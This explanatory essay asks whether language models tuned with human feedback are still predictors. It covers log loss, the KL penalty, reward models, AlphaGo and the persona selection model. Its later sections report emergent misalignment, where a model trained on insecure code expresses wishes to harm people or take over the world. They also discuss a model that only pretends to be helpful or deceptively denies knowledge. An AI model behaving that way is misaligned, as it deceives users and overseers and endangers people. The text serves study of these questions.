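# Whether language models trained with human feedback can be described as predictors

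## How a language model is trained on text and then on human judgements

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Companies build chat products such as ChatGPT by training such a network in two stages. They first train it to predict existing text, much of it from the internet, and then train it to give answers that people approve of. The best-known method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). "Predictor" naturally describes the network after the first stage. People disagree about whether the word still fits after the second, and much of the disagreement is about what each stage trains the network to do.

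### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a text, the network computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. After "The cat is on the", a trained network might give "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.1, and each of many thousands of other tokens a very small probability. To write, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

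Training compares these probabilities with existing text. The usual penalty is the log loss, −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word in the document was "mat", the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If it was "floor", the loss is 2.30. A model that gave probability 1 to the right token would have a loss of zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and it repeats this over a very large number of steps.

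The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that a certain opening occurs many times in the training text, and that "mat" follows it in 70% of cases and "floor" in the other 30%. If the model gives "mat" probability q and "floor" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. There the loss is 0.61. An even split gives a loss of 0.69, and a confident q = 0.9 gives 0.76, because the loss is large each time "floor" turns up. Log loss therefore penalises overconfidence as well as ignorance, and a model that always puts nearly all its probability on the likeliest word does worse than one whose probabilities match how often each word occurs.

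The gap between the loss a model pays and the lowest possible loss has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence measures how much more log-probability p gives an outcome than q does, averaged over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that training on text amounts to minimising this divergence, with the data's distribution as p and the model's as q.

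Small experiments support this argument. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained networks to determine whether a string of bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. A fixed share of the training examples included step-by-step working, and the rest gave only the answer. When the researchers sampled from the trained networks, answers with working appeared at the same rate as in the training data, as the mathematics would lead one to expect. This was a toy setting in which the true frequencies are known, which is never the case for internet text.

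Raw losses are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them to perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss on a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.39, or about 4. On that text, the model does as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over four candidates at every step.

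### From continuing text to answering questions

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may not be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with second-stage training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

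Common misconceptions are another reason, besides rambling, for a second stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. If text reflects belief, a model with the lowest possible log loss will repeat the misconception about half the time. Developers want the model to contain the information that the misconception is common, but not to assert it in half its answers. Predicting the same text more accurately does not help prevent those assertions.

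Even so, the second stage usually begins with more training on prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with their answers. The penalty is still log loss, but often only some of the tokens count towards it. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on an AI research agent, has a typical formula. It multiplies the log loss on each token by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's answer and by 0 if it belongs to the instruction or to the output of a tool, so the network is trained to predict only the answer.

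In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues found that after a single pass over the example answers, further training made the log loss on unseen examples worse. They still trained for 16 passes because people liked the resulting answers better, which suggests that good prediction was already no longer the aim.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Good example answers are expensive, and many requests have no single right answer. It is easier to ask a person which of two answers is better. Asking for a score out of ten works less well, because people struggle to score consistently, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a typical comparison, in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The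 preferred answer, from another model, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The judgements are noisy, with two contractors agreeing on the same pair about 73% of the time.

A reward model turns these choices into a number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, so that it returns a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

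P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

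Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person made. This is log loss again, applied to a person's choice between two answers. The reward model is therefore a predictor in an ordinary sense, and its accuracy can be measured. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models picked the preferred answer about 72% of the time for contractors whose judgements they had trained on and 70% for other contractors. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

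### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

The language model now trains on its own output. It generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that answers with high scores become more probable. In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. There is no human-written answer, and so no next token in an existing text for the model's probabilities to match.

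Developers do not maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of the model it started from, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. In practice the software subtracts β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] from the score of each answer. If training has made an answer ten times more probable than it was at the start, the deduction is 2.3β. Descriptions of the method often call π₀ the base model, and Ziegler and colleagues did measure the penalty from the pretrained model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and the InstructGPT work measure it from the model that has already trained on example answers.

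The penalty uses the same KL divergence as before, but with the model in the other position, so the average is taken over what the tuned model generates instead of what people wrote. Suppose the tuned model drops half of what π₀ would have written (half by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion. The penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β, which a modest gain in reward can outweigh. Under the log loss used in training on text, the same change would make the loss infinite as soon as one of the dropped answers appeared in the data.

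Why have the penalty at all? One reason is that the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it trained on, and a policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores for bad text. Another is variety. As Korbak and colleagues show, if one answer has the highest score, the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on that answer. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

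where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Say π₀ gives 0.8 to a curt answer and 0.2 to a helpful one, and the helpful one scores a point higher. With β = 1 the helpful answer rises to 0.40. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.65, and with β = 0.1 it takes more than 0.999. (Korbak and colleagues read this formula as a Bayesian update of π₀, which is the basis of one of the positions in the dispute.) None of these three numbers is the frequency of anything in the original text. Each depends on a starting probability, a score, and a setting that an engineer picked.

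Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on some public language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to InstructGPT's objective, which trained the model to predict the next token on the original kind of text. This greatly reduced the declines. Dalvi (2025), in the blog essay *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, notes that only this term trains the model directly to predict the next token, though he grants that the penalty does so indirectly by keeping the model close to one that learned by prediction. InstructGPT's training achieved its purpose, as contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

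### Shortcuts and additions since 2022

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same target without a separate reward model. It solves the formula for π* for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels, leaving only log ratios of the two language models' probabilities. Developers can then replace the scores with these log ratios and train the language model directly on the comparisons, again with a log loss on which answer won. The model does not need to generate anything during training.

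The judgements can also come from a rule of thumb instead of from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 125,000 pairs of answers in part of the training of its open model OLMo 3. In each pair, the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was labelled "preferred" and the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model was labelled "rejected", on the assumption that the larger model writes better.

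Current systems also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program supplies the reward, for example by testing whether a sum is correct or whether a piece of code runs. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 rely much more heavily on this last kind of training.

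A bit-counting experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues shows how such training changes a network's probabilities. In one version, a quarter of the training examples included the working. When the software always took the most probable token, the network gave a short answer and was right about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers then switched to rewarding correct answers. Accuracy soon rose to 100%, and the answers grew from a single step to the full fifty, so the network no longer produced long answers at the rate found in the original data. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the procedure can be described as next-token training on the model's own guesses, with each guess weighted by its reward. The loss can therefore keep the same form even when it no longer measures how well the model predicts the original data.

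After both stages, the model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The first stage pulls those probabilities towards the frequencies found in existing text. The second pulls them towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the probabilities the model had when that stage began. The question is whether the model still predicts anything after the second stage, and if so, what.

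## The view that "predictor" is a technical term that still applies

On one view, a tuned model is a predictor because of the kind of function it is, regardless of how it was trained. In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is any function that takes an input and returns an output, or a probability for each possible output. A formula that turns a house's floor area into an estimated price is a predictor. So is a filter that gives an email a 90% probability of being spam, even though the email has already arrived. A predictor in this sense need not forecast the future, be accurate, or have beliefs or desires.

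A tuned model meets this definition just as a base model does, because both return a probability for every possible next token. It is a next-token predictor in the same sense that the filter is a spam predictor.

### What training on preferences leaves unchanged

Training on preferences changes the values of the network's parameters but not their number or arrangement. The output layer still produces next-token probabilities, and the software still samples from them one token at a time. An engineer can usually replace a base model's parameters with the tuned version's and run the same program. The reward model is different because its output layer returns a score instead of next-token probabilities.

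The claim concerns only the network, not the product built around it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Murray Shanahan (2024) defines a large language model in the strict sense as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, which represents the model's prediction for the next token. A chatbot adds two loops. The inner loop samples one token after another to make a reply, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Some systems can also retrieve web pages or run code. In this sense, ChatGPT is an application, and the language model is one component of it. Someone who objects that ChatGPT holds conversations and runs programs is describing the application, and the component may still be a predictor.

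The argument from unchanged architecture applies very broadly, though. Under the definition, an untrained network with random parameters is a next-token predictor, because it returns a probability for every token. So is a network trained to make the log loss as high as possible. A defender can fairly reply that a bad predictor is still a predictor, but calling a predictor bad means comparing its probabilities with something, and the definition does not specify what.

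### From guessing letters to ChatGPT

Researchers described guessing English text as "prediction" long before neural networks could write it. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. After each mistake, the person learned the right letter and moved on. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In another version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 letters.

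Shannon then described an ideal predictor, which guesses letters in order of their probability given the letters before. It turns a text into a list of numbers: 1 where the letter was the most likely continuation, 2 where it was the second most likely, and so on up to 27. A second device with the same rankings can turn the numbers back into the text. Shannon therefore also called the predictor a transducer, a device that translates one sequence into another, and referred to the next letter it predicts "when we think of it as a predicting device". This comes close to supporting the technical view, because it treats "predictor" as one of several descriptions of the same function. He also tested "reverse" prediction, in which the person saw the later letters and guessed the one before them. The first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 in the usual direction.

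In another respect, Shannon's usage asks for more than the bare definition does. His subjects guessed at texts that already existed, one of them a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he checked every guess against the printed letter. The same is true of a later version of the game. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets that paid 27 for 1. Suppose a player always stakes all their money, divided among the 27 symbols. If half of it is on the right letter, their capital grows by a factor of 13.5. A player who starts with one dollar has, after n letters,

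log capital = n log 27 − total log loss,

where the loss on each letter is −log of the share that the player staked on it. The stakes form a full probability distribution, like the output of a language model, and the printed letter decides what each stake pays.

Later researchers replaced the human guesser with a program. Millière and Buckner trace the development of these programs from n-gram models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is by counting word combinations in a collection of texts, to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. They call next-token prediction the "learning objective" of these models, which gives a different reason for using the word "predictor". A base model is a next-token predictor both because of the form of its output and because its training rewarded good predictions, so nobody needs to say which reason they mean. A tuned model's output has the same form, but most of its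 later training rewarded something else.

Shanahan (2022) applied the word "predictor" to chatbots shortly after ChatGPT came out. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he argues that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "little star" is a good answer to "Twinkle twinkle".

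Shanahan thought that RLHF changed this account very little, and that the tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". His example is an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model given the words "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. If the raters are told to favour neutral answers, the tuned model might write "a well-known politician" instead. In his view, the user of the tuned model is asking a slightly different question, namely which words *that users and raters would approve of* are most likely to follow.

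The skew can be large. Suppose the base model gives the compliment and the insult 49% each and the neutral phrase 2%. If the neutral phrase scores just 0.61 points more than the other two, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives it about 90%. A model can change this much on one prompt and hardly at all on most others, so "slightly skewed" may be accurate on average even if it is badly wrong about Frump.

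Shanahan also suggests thinking of the tuned model as a base model trained on a larger dataset, with enough text from raters and users to outweigh the text they dislike. One can always imagine such a dataset. Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so any model is an ideal predictor of text sampled from itself. The same description therefore fits a network with random parameters, and it gives no special reason to call the tuned model a predictor.

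In another thought experiment, a model that produces random sequences of tokens is trained with RLHF alone, given an astronomical number of raters and enough time. The raters would favour the occasional real word, then phrases, then sentences, until the model's capabilities were comparable to those of a conventionally trained one. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it, which supports the idea that a model's history should not decide what we call it. However, models with comparable capabilities can still assign different probabilities to the same text. Without a KL penalty, a model maximises its reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer, even if people rarely give it.

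His later papers are more careful about scope. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional distribution,

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is "the predicted next token". They add the assumption that the sequence comes from the same distribution as public text on the internet, and they limit their discussion to the base model before any reinforcement learning. The strict definition of 2024 contains no such limit. In that paper Shanahan also rejects the reading that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor, a claim that Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, dispute at length.

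The term is still used this way. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, calls next-token prediction the core idea of models like ChatGPT. On his account, a model keeps predicting tokens until it predicts a stop, so even the end of an answer is a prediction. He says that fine-tuning has become less important, but he means fine-tuning for particular tasks such as translation, which general-purpose models can now do from a prompt. Pietsch goes beyond the technical sense when he writes that the model predicts a token by comparing the input with a learned representation of the texts in its training corpora. That is a claim about where the probabilities come from, and for a tuned model it leaves out the human judgements used in tuning.

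Even critics of the word "predictor" tend to accept its technical sense. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) argues that most language models before ChatGPT "truly were next-word predictors" and that a model after RLHF no longer predicts words purely from the statistics of the internet. It grants that current models still make next-word predictions, but argues that this description will become less and less helpful as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

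### Two Go networks with the same output

In work on the board game Go, researchers changed only a network's training and kept the form of its output the same. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two "policy networks" of identical structure that were used in developing AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. Each network takes a position on the board and returns a probability for every legal move.

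The researchers trained the first network on 30 million positions from games that people had played on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human player's move with an accuracy of 57.0%, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. The second network started with the same parameters as the first. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the researchers adjusted it to win more often. The two updates look very similar:

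first network: change in parameters ∝ gradient of log p(a|s)

second network: change in parameters ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s)

Here s is the position and a is a move. For the first network, a is the move a person made. For the second, a is the move the network itself chose, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. So the second network had no human move to match. Silver and colleagues describe its goal as winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy".

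The second network won more than 80% of its games against the first. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The best earlier network trained only on example moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

It is natural to say that the first network predicts moves, but odd to say it of the second. Training did not reward the second network for matching the experts' moves, and it gives probabilities for the moves it might play itself, not for its opponent's replies. Yet the researchers call both networks policy networks, including the one that predicts moves, so being a policy does not by itself stop a network from being a predictor.

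The difference in training also had practical consequences. The full program looks ahead by trying out moves in simulation, and it chooses which move to explore next by adding a bonus to the move's estimated value. The bonus is proportional to

P / (1 + N),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have the same estimated value. If the network gives them 0.40 and 0.20, their bonuses are equal after a single visit to the first. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.01, the search has to visit the first move 96 times before the second catches up. A network that is very sure of one move can therefore keep the search away from good alternatives.

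The first network worked better inside the search, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues say this is "presumably" because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning aims for the single best one. The second network was more useful for judging positions. The researchers had it play 30 million games against itself and trained another network, the value network, to predict the winner from a position in each game. This value network worked better in AlphaGo than one derived from the first policy network. Both policy networks output the move probabilities that the search needed, so an engineer could not have chosen between them on that basis alone.

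AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, learned without any human games. Its network began with random parameters, and after each search it trained to match the probabilities that the search had assigned to the moves, again with a form of log loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* as training the network "to predict AlphaGo's own move selections". A network trained by reinforcement learning can therefore still be called a predictor, provided that there are moves to predict. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

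The parallel with chat models is imperfect because the usual RLHF objective includes a KL penalty, while the update for AlphaGo's second network does not. A tuned language model may therefore still predict human text rather well. But that would be a finding about a particular model, which nobody could infer from the form of its output.

In its technical sense, "predictor" is a true and useful description of the model's interface. The model returns a probability for any next token, so an engineer can sample from it or compute its log loss on any text. If a tuned model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 after a question about the capital of France, software that samples directly from the distribution will write "Paris" 97% of the time. The technical sense doesn't specify whether 0.97 is also the share of human texts that continue this way, the share of raters who would approve, or the chance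 that the answer is correct. Anyone who wants the word to mean more has to say what the model predicts. One candidate, from Shanahan's rewording of the Frump question, is the words that people would approve of.

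## The view that the model is a predictor conditioned on human approval

Conditioning a probability distribution means revising it using evidence. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, but on 60% of the days when the barometer falls, a forecaster who sees the barometer fall should raise the chance of rain from 30% to 60%, and the result is still a forecast. Some researchers think RLHF does something similar to a language model. In their view, the base model predicts text in general, and the tuned model predicts text *given that people approve of it*.

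A prompt can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant without further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers give the model a transcript in which a user talks to a helpful "Assistant", and end the transcript with a new question. One team used fourteen example conversations. The base model is still predicting how the transcript continues, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful answer. If RLHF only does what a very good transcript would do, the tuned model is as much a predictor as the base model was.

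### Deriving the best policy

The mathematical argument for this view comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, whose formula for the best policy under a KL penalty appeared earlier without its derivation. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Both sums are weighted by π(y), so they combine into one:

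J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator is an answer's starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not generally add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The denominator in the second equation is therefore Z × π*(y), and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

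The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best policy. Real networks cannot represent every distribution, but Dymetman (2026) concludes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the highest-scoring policy a network can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same task as matching a target distribution.

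Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each product by their total, 2.15, gives the policy in the fourth column, which scores log 2.15, or 0.77, on the objective. A policy that kept the starting probabilities would score 0.50, and one that always gave answer C would score −0.30, because the penalty would outweigh the extra reward.

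### Reading the formula as Bayes' rule

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then divides by the total. The starting model corresponds to the prior and exp(r/β) to the likelihood.

A likelihood has to be a probability, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never above zero. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward meets this condition without changing the best policy. With β = 1, the likelihoods of A, B and C are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If a judge approves of each answer with these probabilities, someone could get the tuned distribution without training by drawing answers from the starting model and discarding those the judge rejects. The judge would approve about 29% of the answers, of which 28% would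 be A, 38% B and 34% C. The 0.34 in the table is therefore the share of approved answers from the starting model that are C.

Korbak and colleagues also cite experimental results. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends to make text repetitive and less fluent. Generative distributional control, which trains a model to match a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, achieves results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They acknowledge that the Bayesian account has gaps. For example, it does not yet explain another team's finding that the average reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

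The Bayesian form proves less than it seems to, however. Take any two distributions that give every answer some probability, and define the reward as r = β log (π/π₀). The formula then turns π₀ into π exactly. A model that someone has trained to insult its users is also an update of its base model, for a suitable reward. So the view has content only if the condition has a meaning of its own, such as "people would approve of this". (Whether there is a fact about what people would approve of is a further question.)

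### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), therefore separates the claim that RLHF amounts to conditioning in the limit from the stronger claim that the models people actually train are best seen as conditional models. Evan Hubinger and co-authors named the stronger claim the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" in 2023. The main alternative they discuss is that RLHF produces some kind of agent with aims of its own. They regarded the hypothesis as highly uncertain, but it interested them because they thought a powerful predictor might be safer to use than an agent.

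Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be hard to tell what the model is conditioned on. Hubinger and co-authors give the simple case of a reward of 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising that reward is the same as conditioning on there being a cat. The condition is less clear when developers reward helpful answers. The model could end up predicting "a very helpful AI", "an AI pretending to be helpful", or just text that happens to be helpful, all of which fit the reward.

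More training of the same kind would not necessarily rule out a character that only pretends to be helpful. Suppose a network initially treats "helpful AI" as nine times as likely as "AI pretending to be helpful". If both characters would write the same answers to all the training prompts, each example multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio is still nine to one after a million examples. But the characters might act differently on a prompt where the pretender has something to gain. Korbak's formula gives the best distribution of answers to a prompt for which there is a reward, but it does not determine how a network extends what it has learned to other prompts.

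Hubinger and co-authors suggest making the condition more explicit. Raters could estimate the probability that an answer has some property, and developers could use the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. This matches the formula with β = 1, since exponentiating the reward gives back the rater's probability. It would specify which property of the text the model is conditioned on, but not what kind of character the model predicts is writing it.

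### The persona selection model

The character is central to the current version of the idea, the persona selection model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah published it in February 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit several earlier writers with the main ideas. They start from the fact that predicting text often requires modelling people. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. A base model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. According to the persona selection model, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

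They also describe a stricter idea, which they call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. Given some text, a base model implicitly spreads its probability over hypotheses about where the text came from, including what sort of person wrote it. Training on an answer raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. In Korbak's version, training reweights answers instead. If training reweights hypotheses about the author, it should also affect the model's behaviour on subjects the training didn't cover.

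Marks and colleagues set out a range of opinions on how much of the network is still a predictor on this account. On what they call the operating system view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and only the characters inside the simulation have goals. In the strict form of this view, the tuned network is still purely a predictive model, and training has changed only what the Assistant is like or how the simulated world works. The relaxed form allows for light additions. For example, training a model never to write sexual content might add something like a filter that all its text must pass through, in which case the network as a whole would no longer be strictly a predictor.

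The opposite extreme is the idea that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. An intermediate possibility is that training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers want it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as Alice most of the time and as Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Each sentence would be a good prediction of what one of them would say, and neither would lie. But the switching would serve the developers' goal and would not predict anything, so a network can predict each sentence well without being a predictor overall.

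### What surprising generalisation suggests

The best evidence for conditioning on an author is that narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, it then produced text expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues point out that this makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, because a person who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious.

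Such an estimate could change quickly. Suppose a network initially assigns a 98% probability to the assistant being honest and 2% to it being malicious. An honest assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time when nobody has asked for it, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to about 51% after one example of insecure code and 98% after two independent examples.

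Now suppose that the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security. Both kinds of assistant would usually comply, so the same code is hardly any evidence of malice, and the probability stays near 2%. In a similar experiment, researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it explicitly, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Because the answers in the two training sets are essentially the same, an explanation based only on the answers could hardly account for the difference in results.

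In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin replies in German, but on no examples of such replies. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German. This is what one would expect if the model had learned a fact about a character and used it to predict what that character would write. Reward cannot explain the result, because the training did not reward German answers.

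The internal activity of networks also provides evidence. Researchers can break this activity down into "features", patterns that tend to become active in the presence of a particular concept. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening it increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the kind of text used for the first stage of training. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activity that tracks how much a character resembles an AI assistant. This direction was already present in their base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

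Chen and colleagues studied internal patterns for traits such as "evil" and "sycophancy", and found that both prompts and training could shift a model along them. Since a prompt conditions a predictor by definition, Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training does something similar. They caution that features carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may mostly be finding evidence that supports the theory.

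These results support the idea that tuned models draw on characters learned from text, but they are weaker evidence that a tuned model is still a predictor. A network could use its knowledge of people to choose high-scoring answers rather than to predict text. In addition, the insecure-code experiments trained models on given examples, not on a reward model's scores. Learning from examples is much closer to the first stage of training, so it would be less surprising if it preserved a predictor.

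### Counting the evidence many times

Developers often set β well below 1, which gives the reward far more influence than a single observation of approval would have. The formula still holds, but the update it describes is odd. With β = 0.2, the likelihood is exp(r) raised to the fifth power, as if five independent judges had each approved of the answer. In the three-answer example, C makes up 98% of the answers that all five would approve.

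With β = 0.001, there are in effect a thousand judges. If each judge has a 99% chance of approving one answer and a 98% chance of approving another, all thousand are about 26,000 times as likely to approve the first. The model can still be described as a predictor of text that all thousand would approve of. But if there was only one judge, this condition is much stricter than the evidence supports, and the result is further from what people would ordinarily call "text that people approve of".

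Removing the penalty altogether causes a different problem, because the best policy may no longer be unique. In an example from Dymetman, where answers are either valid or invalid, a base model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the valid answers and zero on the others. This is ordinary conditioning, since the valid answers keep their original proportions. If β is exactly zero, though, every policy that gives only valid answers has the same score, so one that always gives the first answer does as well as the conditional distribution.

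Some recent methods for training reasoning models remove the penalty, as both Dymetman and *SAGE* (2026) report. Hubinger and co-authors argue that other features of training, such as stopping early, can also keep a model close to its starting point. That is plausible, but they do not think the mathematical result carries over to those cases. Repeated evidence is therefore a fair answer to the complaint that penalties are weak, but if there is no penalty, any claim that the model is a conditional predictor has to come from observing the model.

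### The two directions of KL divergence

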